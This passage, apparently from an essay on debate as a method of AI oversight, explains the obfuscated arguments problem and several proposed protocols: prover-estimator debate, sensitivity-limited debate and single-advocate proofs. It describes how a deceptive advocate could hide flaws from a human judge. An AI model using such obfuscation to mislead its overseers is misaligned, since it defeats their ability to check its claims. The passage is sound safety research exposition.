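Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020, after it came up in experiments, and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The judge can't solve it by taking Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could then defeat every correct argument by saying the same thing. But if Bob has to locate the mistake, Alice can defeat him with any argument complicated enough to hide one. Halving also fails here, although it worked when Bob had unlimited computing power.

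*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by requiring the advocates to write out the full argument, down to steps a human could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works before anyone asked about it, and they would lose the main advantage of zooming in on a small part of the argument.

### Estimating where the flaw is

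Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the zooming in but change Bob's task. They first circulated the protocol in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low.

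Suppose Alice's claim needs ten subclaims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that the whole claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. In a simplified version of the debate, Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and a human checks whether the subclaim is true. If she is right, she gains the difference between Bob's probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Otherwise she loses that amount. If she picks a subclaim at random and says 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore defend the right answer without finding the false subclaim.

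The full protocol repeats this over several levels. At each level except the last, it compares Bob's new figures with his earlier ones, and Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction of any inconsistency. The rewards grow with each level so that an honest Alice who catches Bob in a contradiction earns more than she lost at earlier levels.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with computing effort comparable to Alice's, even if she hides her flaws. An honest Alice can win only under two conditions:

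- She must be able to answer every subclaim she relies on.
- Her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can have only a small effect on the conclusion.

An argument that depends on ten subclaims all being true is unstable. Even if all ten are true, Bob can give each a 90% chance and declare the overall claim false. Each of his estimates is only slightly off, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them. The protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this form from false ones, and rejects both.

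The guarantees also have drawbacks. The bound on Bob's effort grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, with a factor of about 1,500 for three subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. The guarantee for Bob holds on average over a set of questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so in training Alice would have to settle on a way of arguing before Bob learned to answer it.

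### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that.

For example, suppose the two sides agree that a drug works if most of 99 studies soundly support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the drug doesn't work, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 subclaims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a false one. If Alice had said that 50 studies support the drug, a single false subclaim could have reversed the result, and if only one were false, Bob would have had a 2% chance of picking it. He would do better to object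 that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

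| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reasons, any one of which would be enough | 1 | 100% |
| 66 of 99 studies, majority decides | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Ten steps, all of them necessary | 10 | at least 10% |
| 50 of 99 studies, majority decides | 50 | at least 2% |

A prosecution resembles the first row if it relies on several independent witnesses, any one of whom would be enough to convict, and the third row if it relies on an unbroken chain of custody for a single piece of evidence.

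A debate with several levels multiplies these chances. With five levels and a ρ of 4 at each, a single debate catches a false claim at least one time in 1,024. Running it about 4,700 times raises the chance to 99%. Each run that gets to the bottom ends with one question to the judge, so the judge answers at most about 4,700 questions. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion at the bottom of a tree with 99 subclaims at every branch, but it requires far more reading than the 23 bits needed when Bob can find any error himself.

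Li and colleagues also prove that this number of questions is close to the lowest possible. In the same example, any protocol that is right 99% of the time must ask the judge at least about 1,000 questions. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, and that the advocates can learn about the judge's views only by asking.

The October protocol needs the same kind of argument as prover-estimator debate, and Alice must again be able to answer every subclaim. Its guarantees are stronger because they hold for each individual question and because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to calculate the weights, and doesn't have to know which subclaims are true.

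Both replies work poorly for ordinary mathematical proofs, where one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and debate only the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

### Doing without the opponent

A judge who can ask random questions may not need an opposing advocate. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single advocate can convince such a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. The judge accepts a false answer at most half the time, and repeating the procedure makes that chance as small as necessary.

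But Shamir's method needs the judge's way of deciding to be written down as a computation, because its questions exploit that computation's algebraic structure. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply the method to human judgement, because doing so would require reading the code that produces that judgement. With two advocates, the judge can instead consult their own judgement one small question at a time.

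*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends the single-advocate approach to computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement. The method works if a small fraction of wrong answers would not change the result, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition resembles the requirement that Alice's arguments not be too sensitive. The advocate must fix the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can decide how to break down a claim when Bob asks about it.
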